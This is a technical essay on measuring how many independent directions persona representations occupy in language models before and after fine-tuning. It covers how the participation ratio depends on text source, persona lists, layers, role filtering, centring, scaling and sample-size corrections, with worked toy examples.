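### Own text and shared text

When researchers compare two models by averaging over answers, they can have each model process its own answers or have both process the same ones. Lu and colleagues compared the pretrained and post-trained versions of Gemma by having both process text written by the post-trained model. The cosines between the two models' first three components were 0.93, 0.87 and 0.83, and the cosine between their vectors for any given role was above 0.99.

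Lu and colleagues call the components nearly identical, which slightly overstates their similarity. Those cosines correspond to angles of about 22, 30 and 34 degrees. Directions that close are very similar in a space of thousands of dimensions, but of the ten most extreme roles that Lu and colleagues list for each component, only three are the same in both models. The figure of 0.99 may be uninformative if they compared the vectors before subtracting the mean, because two vectors that share a component ten times as long as their persona-specific parts have a cosine of 0.99 even if those parts are perpendicular. The comparison also covers only directions, not their number or the distances between personas.

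When both models process the same text, any difference in the vectors must come from the models. But shared text can hide a narrowing that each model's own text would reveal. Suppose the original model plays the jester by writing rhyming insults, while the fine-tuned model writes like the Assistant with an occasional pun. If both process the rhyming insults, both will produce activations typical of rhyming insults, and the jester will look as distinct as before. The test would show that the fine-tuned model can still recognise a jester, but would miss that it has become less able or willing to write one.

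Similar activations on shared text are also not very surprising. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) gave 200 questions to models with no common origin and compared how each model arranged them internally. On a scale where 1 means the same arrangement, every pair of models scored between 0.61 and 0.80. *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (2026) shows more directly how shared text can mislead. It compared a reasoning model, QwQ, with its base model while both processed QwQ's own solutions to planning puzzles. As the text went on, the two models' representations adapted in much the same way. The paper concludes that the models differ mainly in what they write, since reasoning models naturally produce the long texts that make this adaptation possible.

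Some of the evidence that persona directions date from pretraining doesn't depend on shared text. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) extracted vectors for four traits, including evil and humour, using text that a pretrained model had written. A pretrained model isn't trained to follow system prompts, so they described a character called Alex and had the model continue a story about what he would do. Adding the vectors to the activations of the post-trained model still made it express the traits. This supports Lu and colleagues' conclusion about where persona directions originate, but it doesn't show that the geometry stayed the same, because vectors from early in pretraining also worked even though some had a cosine of only about 0.3 with their final versions.

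Using each model's own text has the opposite weakness, because the vectors then reflect wording as well as persona. If fine-tuning on code led half the characters to answer in code, their vectors would move away from the rest because code differs from prose. The participation ratio could then change even if the model's representation of the characters stayed the same. Such effects may be large, since Lu and colleagues' persona components explained only 19–34% of the variance in activations in ordinary chat answers, and they think the rest probably reflects content and syntax.

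Researchers could separate the two effects by having both models process both sets of answers. The participation ratios below are invented to illustrate each kind of narrowing.

| Answers written by | Processed by | Only the writing narrows | Only the representation narrows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | Original model | 20 | 20 |
| Original model | Fine-tuned model | 20 | 12 |
| Fine-tuned model | Original model | 12 | 20 |
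| Fine-tuned model | Fine-tuned model | 12 | 12 |

Comparing each model on its own text gives a fall from 20 to 12 in both cases. The cases differ in the two middle rows, although real results would probably be less clean. Post-trained models also process their own text differently from other text, which complicates the comparison. G. and Lindsey found that these models predicted the next token with more confidence after their own words than after another model's, even when all the models were playing a pirate or a scientist. The pretrained model they tested showed no such gap. A fine-tuned model's activations on the original's answers might therefore differ simply because it did not write them. The effect may be small for two versions of one model, which often write alike.

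Recording at the end of the prompt avoids the choice only because it is also a shared-text method, in which every model processes the same descriptions. It would miss a narrowing that appears only in the answers, and some of the variety it measures comes from differences in how the descriptions are worded.

### Which personas to include

The participation ratio also depends on the list of characters. The four invented personas from the earlier sections have a participation ratio of 2. Adding three near-copies each of the tour guide and the hermit gives a list of four tour guides, four hermits, a jester and a judge. Variance along the line from tour guide to hermit rises from 9 to 14.4, out of a total of 18 in both cases. The participation ratio falls to 1.47, even though the model has not changed.

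Real lists of personas often contain near-copies. Xu and colleagues combined 1,500 descriptions of people, covering various professions and values, with 500 literary characters. Teachers, doctors and engineers formed dense clusters of similar roles, while fictional characters tended to be isolated. A list of mostly occupations therefore gives a lot of weight to small differences between professionals, and fine-tuning could make all the ghosts and oracles hard to tell apart with little effect on the count. Adding more fantastical beings would instead increase the variance along the direction that separates them from the Assistant.

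For this reason, results from different lists are not comparable. When Lu and colleagues replaced roles with traits, the number of components for Llama fell from 19 to 7. But the calculation also changed, since each trait vector is the difference between answers with the trait and answers without it. They acknowledge that their list of roles is probably incomplete. A study of fine-tuning can at least fix its list in advance, use the same list for the original and fine-tuned models, and report occupations and fictional beings separately. It should also keep the number of personas equal, because the number itself affects the estimate.

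### Which layer to use

Studies disagree about where in a model personas differ most. Lu and colleagues used the middle layer. Xu and colleagues tried layers 12 to 20 in three smaller models and kept the layer where distances between vectors best predicted behaviour (14 or 16). *Localizing Persona Representations in LLMs* (Cintas, Rateike and colleagues, 2025) found large differences between personas only in the final third of the layers. The drop that Costa and Vicente reported was clearest in the last few layers.

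These findings don't necessarily conflict. The final layers feed directly into the choice of the next token, so at the end of a prompt their activations may largely reflect how the answer will begin. If fine-tuning led every character to open with the same phrase, the participation ratio could fall in those layers even if the characters remained distinct in the middle layers. A drop confined to the final layers is therefore weaker evidence of damaged personas than a drop throughout the model.

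The choice of layer may matter less for some measures. Xu and colleagues estimated an intrinsic dimension between 15 and 23, and for each model the estimate varied by only two or three between layers 12, 16 and 20. (This is a local dimension, so it can't be compared with the 4 to 19 components that Lu and colleagues found.) The safest practice is to report every layer, or to choose one using the original model alone, because someone who searches 94 layers for the largest change after fine-tuning will probably find a large one by chance.

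### Roles that the filter removes

The judge's filter suits Lu and colleagues' original purpose, because if a model answers as the Assistant when asked to be a ghost, those answers give no evidence of how it represents ghosts. In a comparison before and after fine-tuning, however, the filter can remove the very roles that the fine-tuned model has stopped playing.

Suppose the original model plays 100 roles whose vectors are all equally far apart, which gives a participation ratio of 99. After fine-tuning, it plays 60 of them as before and answers as the Assistant for the other 40. Suppose also that the Assistant's vector is as far from each of the 60 as they are from each other. The new participation ratio then depends only on how researchers treat the 40 lost roles.

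| Roles included | PR, original model | PR, fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Only roles that pass the filter in both models | 59 | 59 |
| All roles that pass in each model | 99 | 59 |
| All 100 roles, without a filter | 99 | 10.6 |

Matching the roles hides the loss completely, even though it seems the most careful approach. Dropping the filter exaggerates the loss, because the 40 identical vectors form a cluster whose distance from everything else dominates the spectrum. The middle row comes closest to the number of characters the model still plays, but it mixes the loss with the effect of having fewer vectors.

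The filter can also distort the vectors of the roles that remain. One role's vector may average over nearly 1,200 answers and another's over ten. Those ten may come from a few questions that happened to suit the role, so the vector partly reflects the topics of those questions. A role can move from full to partial role-play after fine-tuning, and it's not obvious whether "fully jester" in the original model should be matched with "somewhat jester" in the fine-tuned one.

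The share of responses that pass the filter is therefore worth reporting as a result. Moskvoretskii and colleagues reported it for every stage of pretraining they tested, and marked the stages where they could build no vector because the model's text was incoherent or failed to express the trait. Vectors from stages with low pass rates could steer as strongly as those from later stages. A model that rarely plays a character may still represent it well, so a fall in the pass rate and a fall in the participation ratio can indicate different kinds of loss. In the invented example, an accurate report would give both the drop in passing roles from 100 to 60 and the matched ratio of 59.

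## Centring and scaling the vectors

Once researchers have a vector for every persona, they usually subtract a mean vector from each, and they may also rescale the vectors or their coordinates. These steps can change the participation ratio (PR) more than fine-tuning does, so the choice of steps can hide a real loss of diversity or make a loss appear where none has occurred.

### What an uncentred count measures

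Persona vectors from one model share a large component because the same weights produce them from similar prompts. Without centring, this component counts as a direction of its own. If m is the mean vector and C the covariance matrix, the uncentred second-moment matrix is C + mmᵀ, and mmᵀ is often much larger than C.

Suppose that the persona vectors vary along 50 directions, with a variance of 1 along each, and that their mean is perpendicular to all 50 and has a squared length of 450. The centred PR is 50² / 50 = 50. The uncentred PR is 500² / (450² + 50) = 1.23, because the mean accounts for nine-tenths of the vectors' average squared length.

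The uncentred PR is also more sensitive in this example to the mean's length than to the number of directions. If fine-tuning halves the mean's squared length without changing the differences between personas, the PR rises by 21%, to 1.49. If it erases 25 of the 50 directions, the PR falls by only 10%, to 1.11. If fine-tuning does both, the PR stays at 1.23, and a researcher would miss the loss of half the directions.

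The mean in the example is realistically large, giving two persona vectors an average cosine of about 0.9. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (2026) measured the cosine between activations at random pairs of tokens in five families of open models. The average exceeded 0.85 at mid-depth in every model and reached 0.99 in some layers of OPT and Qwen3. For vectors of equal length, an average cosine of 0.99 keeps the uncentred PR below 1.03, however varied the personas are. Persona vectors are probably at least as similar as activations at random tokens, because researchers record them at comparable points in the text. In most of these families the cosine also dropped sharply in the last two layers, so the uncentred PR could rise there for reasons unrelated to personas.

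*When Rank Rises as LLMs Degrade* (2026) found that centring can change the value of a dimension count and, in some conditions, whether the count appears to rise or fall. It adds that whether an implementation centres the vectors is rarely reported. The average cosine measures how alike the vectors are overall more directly than an uncentred count does.

### Which vector to subtract

A comparison of two models can centre the vectors on any of several reference points. Subtracting a vector r instead of the mean m gives the matrix C + (m − r)(m − r)ᵀ. The extra term adds variance along the line from r to m and is zero only if r = m.

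Subtracting each model's own mean leaves only the differences between that model's personas. Working from the differences between every pair of personas instead would give the same result. Costa and Vicente centre their vectors, so a shift shared by every persona does not affect their counts.

Subtracting the original model's mean from both sets of vectors is riskier, because a uniform shift can then look like a collapse in diversity. Suppose fine-tuning moves every persona by the same vector, with a squared length of 50, perpendicular to the 50 directions in which the personas differ. The differences between personas don't change, but the shift adds an eigenvalue of 50, and PR falls from 50 to 100² / (50² + 50) = 3.9. (If the shift lies along one of the 50 directions, PR falls to 3.8.) Even a shift with a squared length of 5, a tenth of the total variance, would lower PR to 40.

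This mistake is easy to make because software for principal component analysis usually centres new data using the mean of the data it was fitted to. Studies of emergent misalignment are particularly vulnerable to it, since narrow fine-tuning may well move all the personas in a similar direction. The shift is worth reporting separately, for example as its squared length divided by the total variance.

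The pooled mean is the average of both models' vectors. In the same example it lies halfway between the two models' means, so each model gains an extra eigenvalue of 12.5 and has a PR of 18.9. This avoids a false difference between the models, but both counts are much too low. A pooled mean makes more sense for a single count over all the vectors from both models. Schaeffer and colleagues explain that the pooled covariance is the average covariance within the groups plus the covariance of their means. A pooled count therefore includes the difference between the two models as one of its directions.

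Researchers can also subtract the vector of the default Assistant. Lu and colleagues obtained this vector by asking the model the same questions they used for the roles, with four system prompts instructing it to behave normally and also with no system prompt. They call the direction from the average role to this vector the Assistant Axis. The cosine between this axis and the first principal component was above 0.71 at the middle layer in all three models. Measuring from the Assistant instead of the average role therefore adds variance mostly along the first component, which already has the most.

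For instance, a persona set might have eigenvalues 10, 1, 1 and 1, with the Assistant two standard deviations from the mean along the first direction. Measuring from the Assistant instead of the mean raises the largest eigenvalue to 50 and lowers PR from 1.64 to 1.12. If fine-tuning then moves the Assistant halfway towards the average persona and changes no other persona, PR rises to 1.31. Measuring from the Assistant could be useful to someone studying how far characters depart from it, but it would mislead someone studying how they differ from each other.

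The table compares the four choices for the shift with a squared length of 50. For the last row, the Assistant starts at a squared distance of 100 from the average persona, in a direction of its own, and shifts with the other personas.

| Vector subtracted | Question | PR, original model | PR, fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each model's own mean | In how many ways do a model's personas differ from each other? | 50 | 50 |
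| Original model's mean | In how many ways do personas differ from the original model's average persona? | 50 | 3.9 |
| Pooled mean | In how many ways do personas differ from the average over both models? | 18.9 | 18.9 |
| Each model's default Assistant | In how many ways do personas differ from that model's Assistant? | 2.2 | 2.2 |

Claims that a model has lost diversity among its personas are about the first question, so each model's own mean is the natural default.

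### Averaging across personas or across coordinates

Centring usually means averaging each coordinate over all the personas and subtracting the result. It can also mean averaging each persona's vector over its coordinates and subtracting that number from every coordinate. Chun and colleagues, whose examples come mainly from neuroscience, call the PR after the first operation "task dimensionality" and the PR after the second "neuron dimensionality". The two generally differ, but without any centring, the rows and columns of a table give the same PR.

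The four invented personas from the earlier sections have a PR of 2 after researchers subtract the average persona. Subtracting each persona's own average score instead hides a real difference and lowers PR to 1. The tour guide, who scores 8 for both warmth and formality, and the hermit, who scores 2 for both, become identical at (0, 0), although they were opposites. The jester moves to (3, −3) and the judge to (−3, 3), so all the variation lies along one line.

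With 4,096 coordinates, subtracting each vector's average across its coordinates does less harm but also helps less. It removes only the direction in which every coordinate changes by the same amount. Most of the mean persona vector usually lies outside that direction and stays in the data, so neuron dimensionality can be nearly as low as an uncentred count.

Chun and colleagues recommend task dimensionality for studying how a system represents a set of inputs, and neuron dimensionality for studying how its units vary together. A persona set is a set of inputs, so task dimensionality is appropriate here. The terms "row centring" and "column centring" are best avoided because they are ambiguous. Chun and colleagues describe task centring in one place as subtracting each column's mean and in another as row centring, presumably because the average runs over the rows.

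### When each row is a single response

Some tables have one row per response, so the jester persona has a separate row for each question. The rows then differ by question as well as by persona, and subtracting one overall mean does not remove the differences between questions.

Those differences can be large. Schaeffer and colleagues compared text embeddings (vectors that represent a passage's meaning) of answers that models gave without personas. The median cosine similarity was about 0.11 between answers to different prompts and 0.70 to 0.72 between answers to the same prompt, even when those answers expressed different ideas. This is indirect evidence about activations while a model is in character, but it suggests that the question could easily affect them more than the persona does.

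Suppose the personas differ along 10 directions with a variance of 1 and the questions differ along 5 other directions with a variance of 20. PR is then 110² / 2,010 = 6.0. If fine-tuning erases half of the persona directions, PR falls only to 5.5. Subtracting each question's average over all personas from the responses to that question removes the differences between questions. The same loss then halves PR from 10 to 5, as it should. In real data, the centred responses also contain sampling noise and each persona's particular reactions to particular questions, so PR is usually higher when computed from single responses than from persona averages.

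If every role answers the same questions and researchers average over all the answers, ordinary centring removes the effect of the questions. It doesn't if filtering leaves the roles with answers to different questions. Subtracting each question's average before averaging by role reduces this problem, though it can't recover answers that the model never gave in character. Each model needs its own question averages, because a shift between models would otherwise remain in the data.

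### Coordinates with very large values

A few coordinates of the residual stream can dominate a count because their values are so large. *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (2026) reports that Timkey and van Schijndel called these coordinates "rogue dimensions" in 2021 and showed that they dominated cosine similarity. Their remedy was to standardise each coordinate.

Current models still have such coordinates. *Which the Eye Fears* (2026) found between 5 and 10 of them in each of four models, with maximum values from 280 to 3,920. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) found even larger differences between models, with activations reaching about 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B but only 30 to 40 in Llama-3-8B. In the models with large activations in their middle layers, one or two components explained 50–90% of the variance there, whereas models whose activations grew gradually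 needed hundreds. Comparing counts between model families is therefore unreliable without first checking for these coordinates.

*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) traces the large values to a few early feed-forward blocks, the parts of a layer that process each token separately. The values then persist in the residual stream, mostly at the start of a text and at delimiters. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) identifies them as the main cause of a drop in an entropy-based count in the middle layers.

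Centring removes much of the problem if every persona vector contains the same large value. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) found in Qwen3-4B that the affected tokens had nearly the same direction and length whatever the input. But small variations in a large value can still lower the centred PR. A coordinate with a mean of 2,000 and a standard deviation of 20, or 1% of the mean, has a variance of 400. Alongside 50 directions with a variance of 1 each, it gives a centred PR of 450² / (400² + 50) = 1.27.

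Averaging over the tokens in each answer could create such variation. If one delimiter in each answer has a value of 2,000 in this coordinate, it adds 10 to the average for a 200-token answer but 5 for a 400-token one. Talkative and terse characters would then differ along the dominant direction just because of the length of their answers.

It's hard to say how much this affects persona studies, because the two studies below used activations from ordinary text, not persona vectors. *When Rank Rises as LLMs Degrade* reports an effective rank of 1.06 for the raw activations at an intermediate layer of a healthy model with 1,024 coordinates. PR can't exceed effective rank, so it was between 1 and 1.06. *Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models* (2026) found a much milder effect after centring. On average, the largest coordinate held 9% of the total variance (between 1% and 17% across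 models), and the top five held 19%. Differences in whether the samples included special tokens may explain part of the gap.

If one coordinate holds a share p of the total variance, PR cannot exceed 1/p², which helps in judging the risk. A share of 9% allows a PR of up to 123, and 17% allows up to 35. A share of 90% would cap PR at 1.23, however the remaining variance among the personas was spread across the other coordinates.

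The final layer needs a separate check. *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic* (2025) found that many models have outlier coordinates in this layer that favour frequent words as the next token, and that most of these were not outliers in earlier layers. Costa and Vicente do not describe rescaling the coordinates, so these outliers could have contributed to the drop they reported in the final layer. Recomputing the count without the few coordinates that vary most would test this.

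### Standardising, normalising and whitening

Standardising means subtracting each coordinate's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. (Lu and colleagues describe their role vectors as "standardized", but they only subtract the mean.) The covariance matrix of standardised coordinates is the correlation matrix. With d coordinates, its eigenvalues add up to d, so

correlation-based PR = d² / (sum of all squared correlations)

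Scaling every coordinate to unit variance gives them all the same weight, so PR depends only on how strongly they correlate. This prevents a high-variance coordinate from dominating, but it also amplifies coordinates that hardly vary. If 10 independent coordinates carry persona differences with a variance of 1 and another 40 contain only noise with a variance of 0.01, the covariance-based PR is 10.8 and the correlation-based PR is 50.

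*When Rank Rises as LLMs Degrade* uses covariance for this reason, arguing that differences in variance between coordinates are part of what a researcher wants to measure. Standardising causes the same problem with questionnaires. In a fine-tuned version of DeepSeek-V3.1 that Costa and Vicente left out of their main analysis, 75% of the ratings were 5, the maximum. Standardising nearly constant answers would give a few stray ratings as much weight as real disagreements, and an item that every persona rates 5 has no defined correlation with any other item.

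Normalising instead divides each vector by its own length, or by its root mean square, which differs only by a constant factor. In *When Rank Rises as LLMs Degrade*, normalising each token's vector raised the effective rank from 1.06 to 309. This works well when the large values mainly make some vectors longer than others, but less well when only some persona vectors contain a huge coordinate, because those vectors still point in a different direction from the rest. Normalising also discards any real information in the lengths.

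Schaeffer and colleagues use embeddings of length 1 and then centre them. The order matters because centring first and normalising afterwards would place every persona at the same distance from the mean. A bland character that barely differs from the average would then count as much as a distinctive one, such as a ghost.

Whitening rescales and rotates the vectors so that the original model's personas have a variance of 1 in every direction and no correlations between coordinates. Researchers then apply the same transformation to the fine-tuned model's vectors. Standardising equalises the variance of individual coordinates only, whereas whitening also equalises it along directions that combine several coordinates.

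The effects are easiest to compare in one example. The original model has 50 independent coordinates, each with mean 0 and variance 1, plus the large coordinate described above, with mean 2,000 and variance 400. Fine-tuning reduces the variance of 40 of the 50 ordinary coordinates to 0.01 and changes nothing else. The personas therefore lose most of their differences.

| Treatment | PR, original model | PR, fine-tuned model |
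|---|---|---|
| Centring only | 1.27 | 1.05 |
| Standardising by each model's own standard deviations | 51 | 51 |
| Standardising by the original model's standard deviations | 51 | 11.8 |
| Normalising each vector, then centring | 50 | 10.8 |
| Whitening by the original model | 51 | 11.8 |

Centring alone nearly hides the loss, and standardising each model separately hides it completely. Dividing both models' vectors by the original model's standard deviations avoids this. The advice differs from that on means because a shared shift doesn't indicate a change in diversity, whereas a change in spread may be what the researcher wants to measure.

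Whitening gives the same result as standardising by the original model here only because the coordinates are independent. Its serious drawback as a measure of loss is that the original model's PR automatically equals the number of directions kept, which is the maximum, so the fine-tuned model's PR can never be higher. An increase in variance along one direction can therefore register as a loss. For example, whitening turns the spectrum 10, 1, 1, 1 into four equal eigenvalues with a PR of 4. The whitened PR falls to 3.66 if fine-tuning reduces the largest eigenvalue to 4, but it also falls, to 3.57, if fine-tuning doubles that eigenvalue to 20.

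Whitening also gives low-variance directions as much weight as high-variance ones, even if they are mostly noise. When there are fewer personas than coordinates, some directions have no variance, so researchers have to drop them or add a small constant to every eigenvalue, and the result can depend heavily on this choice. Researchers can avoid the built-in maximum by estimating the scales from a separate sample, such as the original model's activations on ordinary conversations, and applying them to both models.

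Whitening is more useful for checking whether a particular direction matters. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) reports that a base-versus-instruct persona axis in Qwen2.5 remains after whitening, which makes it less likely that the axis is a by-product of a few high-variance directions.

A coordinate count can also be called a PR, but it cannot replace any of these treatments. *Variable-Width Transformers* (2026) applies the PR formula to the sum of squared activations in each coordinate, without computing eigenvalues. The result is close to 1 if one coordinate dominates, so it detects outliers well, but it does not account for correlations between coordinates. In the toy model with fewer kinds of difference, warmth and formality each have a variance of 8.5 and always rise and fall together. For their centred scores, the coordinate count is 2, while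 the ordinary PR is 1.

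## How the number of personas changes the estimate

Two studies of the same model can report different participation ratios (PRs) because one used 50 personas and the other used 1,000, even if both centred and scaled their vectors identically. The naive estimate, the uncorrected PR of a limited list of personas, is usually lower than the PR of the larger population the list represents. This underestimation can make two models appear to differ when they don't, or hide a real difference between them.

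### Why a short list gives a low count

A list of two personas always has a PR of 1, however varied the model's repertoire is. The number of personas also limits PR in longer lists, but less severely. For vectors of equal length, PR is the inverse of the average squared cosine, and that average includes a value of 1 for each persona's comparison with itself. These self-comparisons lower PR more in a short list because they make up a larger share of the comparisons.

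Suppose the squared cosine between two different personas averages 1/50, so that an unlimited population would have a PR of 50. In a list of 48 personas, one comparison in 48 is between a persona and itself. The average squared cosine over all comparisons is then 1/48 + (47/48)/50, or 0.0404, and the PR is 24.7. The self-comparisons are 2% of the comparisons but contribute about half of the sum of squared cosines. With 1,000 personas they contribute about 5%, and the PR is 47.7.

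The eigenvalues show the same bias. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026), which measures the dimensionality of token representations in transformers, explains that eigenvalues from a sample are more spread out than the true ones. Suppose personas vary equally along 50 directions, so that all 50 true eigenvalues equal 1. The Marchenko–Pastur law, a standard result in random-matrix theory, then gives sample eigenvalues from about 0.6 to 1.5 for 1,000 personas, and from 0 to about 4 for 48 personas. PR falls as eigenvalues become less equal, so it is lower with 48 personas than with 1,000. *Through the Looking Glass* adds that this bias is worst where the true dimensionality is highest, and that noise in the vectors raises PR.

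### The scaling law

Chun and colleagues derived an approximate formula for the naive estimate:

1/PR ≈ 1/N + 1/d + 1/D

Here N is the number of personas, d is the number of coordinates in each vector, and D is the PR with unlimited personas and coordinates. The formula adds the reciprocals of these three numbers, so the smallest has the most influence on the result. Strictly, the formula gives the average of 1/PR over many random samples.

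The 1/d term is there because neuroscientists usually record only some of the neurons in a brain region. Researchers can read all 4,096 coordinates of a residual stream, so they don't need to estimate what the missing ones would have added. If D refers to those coordinates, the term drops out, leaving

PR ≈ N·D / (N + D)

The 1/d term could matter when a questionnaire's items represent a wider range of possible questions. With 30 items, 100 personas and a D of 50, the full formula gives a PR of only 15.8.

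The formula assumes that researchers draw the personas independently, that the vectors have a mean of zero and similar lengths, and that N and D are large. The full version makes the same assumptions about the coordinates. The table applies the short version to a model whose D falls from 50 to 40 after fine-tuning, a true loss of 20%.

| Number of personas | PR when D = 50 | PR when D = 40 | Measured loss |
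|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 24.5 | 21.8 | 10.9% |
| 200 | 40.0 | 33.3 | 16.7% |
| 1,000 | 47.6 | 38.5 | 19.2% |

Using the same number of personas in both models prevents a false difference, since an unchanged D gives the same PR for both. But it also makes a real difference look smaller. For small changes, the measured percentage loss is roughly the true loss multiplied by N/(N + D). A study with 48 personas that finds no clear change is therefore weak evidence that nothing changed. Even 1,000 personas may be too few if D is large. For example, if D is 500, a true loss of 20% would appear as 14.3%.

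Outliers can produce a false difference even when the lists contain the same number of personas. In their appendix, Chun and colleagues let the vectors vary in length and replace N with Nψ. The factor ψ is the square of the mean squared length, divided by the mean fourth power of the length. It is 1 if all the vectors are equally long and smaller if a few are much longer than the rest.

Suppose 200 personas have a D of 50, and one of them lies ten times as far from the mean as the others. Then Nψ is 8.8, and the naive estimate falls from 40 to about 7.5. This could happen if one persona's vector contained one of the very large activation values described in the previous section. If it happened only in the fine-tuned model, the personas would seem to have lost most of their dimensions. Researchers can check for this by computing Nψ from the pairwise table G, as the squared trace divided by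 the sum of the squared diagonal entries. If Nψ is close to N in both models, outliers are not a serious problem.

### Lists of unequal length

When researchers discard roles that a model did not play properly, they may keep more personas for one model than for the other. Suppose they keep 275 for the original model and 180 for the fine-tuned one. If D is 50 for both models, the PRs are 42.3 and 39.1. This apparent loss of 7.5% comes entirely from having fewer personas for the fine-tuned model.

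Persona lists of different lengths can also hide a loss. Fine-tuning might make a model more willing to play unusual roles, so that 180 personas pass the filter before fine-tuning and 275 pass afterward. If D also fell from 50 to 45, PR would fall only from 39.1 to 38.7, and a true loss of 10% would look like a loss of 1%.

A simple remedy is to shorten the longer list at random to match the shorter one. The neuroscience study *Transformation of valence signaling in a striatopallidal circuit* did this for animals with different numbers of recorded neurons, drawing the same number from each dataset 1,000 times and reporting the average PR. Schaeffer and colleagues used samples of equal size when they compared their 750 metaphors about time with 2,150 from an earlier study. For the two persona lists, repeatedly drawing 180 of the 275 gives an estimate of about 39.1 for both lists. This removes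 the false difference, but both estimates now have the larger bias of the shorter list.

Using the same personas is better than only matching their number, because two random lists of equal length can differ in content. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) compared the survey answers of real people with the answers that Gemini and GPT-5-mini gave on their behalf. It kept only the 12,442 respondents with valid answers on all 15 outcomes in all three sources, so missing answers could not cause a difference in PR. The number of respondents hardly matters here, because a sample this large lowers a PR of at most 15 by only about 0.1%. A more realistic concern is that people with complete answers may differ from those without.

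Keeping only the personas that both models play can hide the loss of the others. Costa and Vicente avoided this problem because they recorded activations at the end of the prompt, so they had no answers to filter and could use the same 1,000 personas for all three models.

### Removing the self-comparisons

Matching the lists makes the bias equal but does not remove it. To remove it, Chun and colleagues exclude the comparisons that cause it. Dividing both parts of the pairwise formula for PR by N² turns them into averages over all pairs of personas i and j:

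PR = (mean of Gᵢᵢ·Gⱼⱼ) / (mean of Gᵢⱼ²)

In an unlimited population, two random draws would practically never be the same persona, so nearly every pair would consist of two different personas. In a list of N personas, however, one pair in N consists of a persona and itself, and contributes Gᵢᵢ² to both averages. This has little effect on the numerator, where the other terms are about as large if the vectors have similar lengths. In the denominator, it is typically about D times as large as the other terms, so the denominator is too high and PR is too low. For vectors that don't need centring, the corrected estimate leaves out these pairs:

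corrected PR = (mean of Gᵢᵢ·Gⱼⱼ over i ≠ j) / (mean of Gᵢⱼ² over i ≠ j)

In the example with one distant persona among 200, this gives 50 instead of about 7.5, provided the outlier's direction is no more similar to the other personas' directions than those are to each other. *The geometry and dimensionality of brain-wide activity* gives a closely related formula for neurons. As the number of neurons grows without limit, the terms that pair a neuron with itself vanish from the denominator, leaving only the covariances between different neurons.

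Centring makes the correction more complicated. Each centred vector contains a small part of every other persona, because all of them contribute to the mean that researchers subtract. Two centred vectors are therefore not independent even if they belong to different personas. The difference between two personas avoids this problem, because any shared mean cancels. Let x stand for a persona's uncentred vector, and take four distinct personas i, j, k and l. The corrected estimate is

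corrected PR = (mean of |xᵢ − xⱼ|²·|xₖ − xₗ|²) / (mean of ((xᵢ − xⱼ)·(xₖ − xₗ))²)

with both averages taken over every choice of four distinct personas. The two differences have no persona in common, so they are independent. On average, the numerator is then four times the squared sum of the true eigenvalues, and the denominator is four times the sum of their squares. The factor of four cancels. Chun and colleagues write the estimator as a combination of averages over G, but multiplying out the brackets shows that it is the same.

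With 1,000 personas, there are about 124 billion ways to choose two such pairs. Chun and colleagues therefore rewrite the averages as ordinary sums, minus the terms in which a persona appears more than once. The computing time then grows with the size of the data at the same rate as for the naive estimate.

The four invented personas from the earlier sections are just enough for the centred version. They can form two pairs in three ways.

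| Differences compared | Product of squared lengths | Squared inner product |
|---|---|---|
| Tour guide − jester and judge − hermit | 1,296 | 1,296 |
| Tour guide − judge and jester − hermit | 1,296 | 1,296 |
| Tour guide − hermit and jester − judge | 5,184 | 0 |
| Mean | 2,592 | 864 |

The corrected PR is 2,592 / 864 = 3, which is impossible for vectors with two coordinates. The correction assumes random draws, but these four personas sit at the corners of a square, one at each. Four random draws from those corners would include all four only 9% of the time. If the four personas are the whole population of interest, the naive estimate of 2 is exact.

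Lu and colleagues compiled their 275 roles with a language model's help instead of drawing them from a population. If such a list covers the possible characters more evenly than random draws would, the corrected estimate will be too high. If every persona were equally far from every other, the denominator would be zero and the estimate infinite. The 1,000 personas that Costa and Vicente took from a larger collection are probably closer to a random sample. For random draws from a pool of known size, Chun and colleagues provide a separate version that estimates the PR of the whole pool.

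Near-copies cause the opposite error. Suppose a list contains 200 roles with a D of 50, and each role has two nearly identical vectors, one from full role-play and one from partial role-play. The correction removes each vector's comparison with itself but not with its near-copy, so the corrected estimate is about 44.5. Averaging only over pairs of different roles would fix this. If a list contains too many personas of one kind, such as occupations, Chun and colleagues suggest weighting each persona in inverse proportion to how common its category is in the sample, which requires someone to decide what the categories are.

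A small bias remains even when the assumptions hold. The numerator and denominator are each correct on average, but their ratio is not, because a denominator that is too small changes the ratio more than one that is too large by the same amount. In the approximation by Chun and colleagues, this bias is proportional to D/N, whereas the correction removes a bias of roughly D²/N. The remaining bias is close to zero if every persona is about equally similar to the rest of the population. Averaging the numerators and denominators over repeated samples before dividing reduces this bias further.

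The correction also magnifies random error. With 48 personas, naive estimates of 23.5 and 25.5 correspond to D values of about 46 and 54, so an 8% gap becomes 17%. The correction magnifies a true loss in the same way. Correcting a small study therefore gives a fairer idea of the size of a change, but it doesn't make the change much easier to distinguish from chance.

### Tests of the correction

Chun and colleagues first tested the estimator on artificial data of known dimensionality. They gave each input and each artificial neuron 50 random numbers, took the inner product of the two lists as the neuron's response, and added a little noise. They varied the number of inputs while keeping 100 neurons, and varied the number of neurons while keeping 200 inputs. The estimator that corrects for the sampling of both inputs and neurons stayed close to the true value of 50 over a wide range, with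 a very small bias when there were very few inputs or neurons. With 200 inputs and 100 neurons, the scaling law gives a naive estimate of about 28.6.

The test on a language model is more relevant here. Chun and colleagues ran 483 sentences in each of nine languages, including English, Korean and Kazakh, through a pretrained Llama 3 model. They recorded the 4,096 activations at each sentence's last token, computed the dimensionality separately for each language, and averaged the results. They repeated this on random subsets of the sentences. Correcting only for the limited number of sentences worked as well as correcting for both sentences and coordinates, while correcting only for coordinates was no better than the naive estimate, as expected when every coordinate is available.

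With a tenth of the sentences, or about 48 per language, the naive estimate was much too low at every layer. It still showed dimensionality rising towards the middle of the model and then falling, but the corrected estimate also showed finer differences between layers. The scaling law explains both results. For a fixed N, a higher D always gives a higher PR, so the layers stay in the same order, but the differences between them shrink. With 48 sentences, layers with D values of 50 and 100 would have naive estimates of 24.5 and 32.4.

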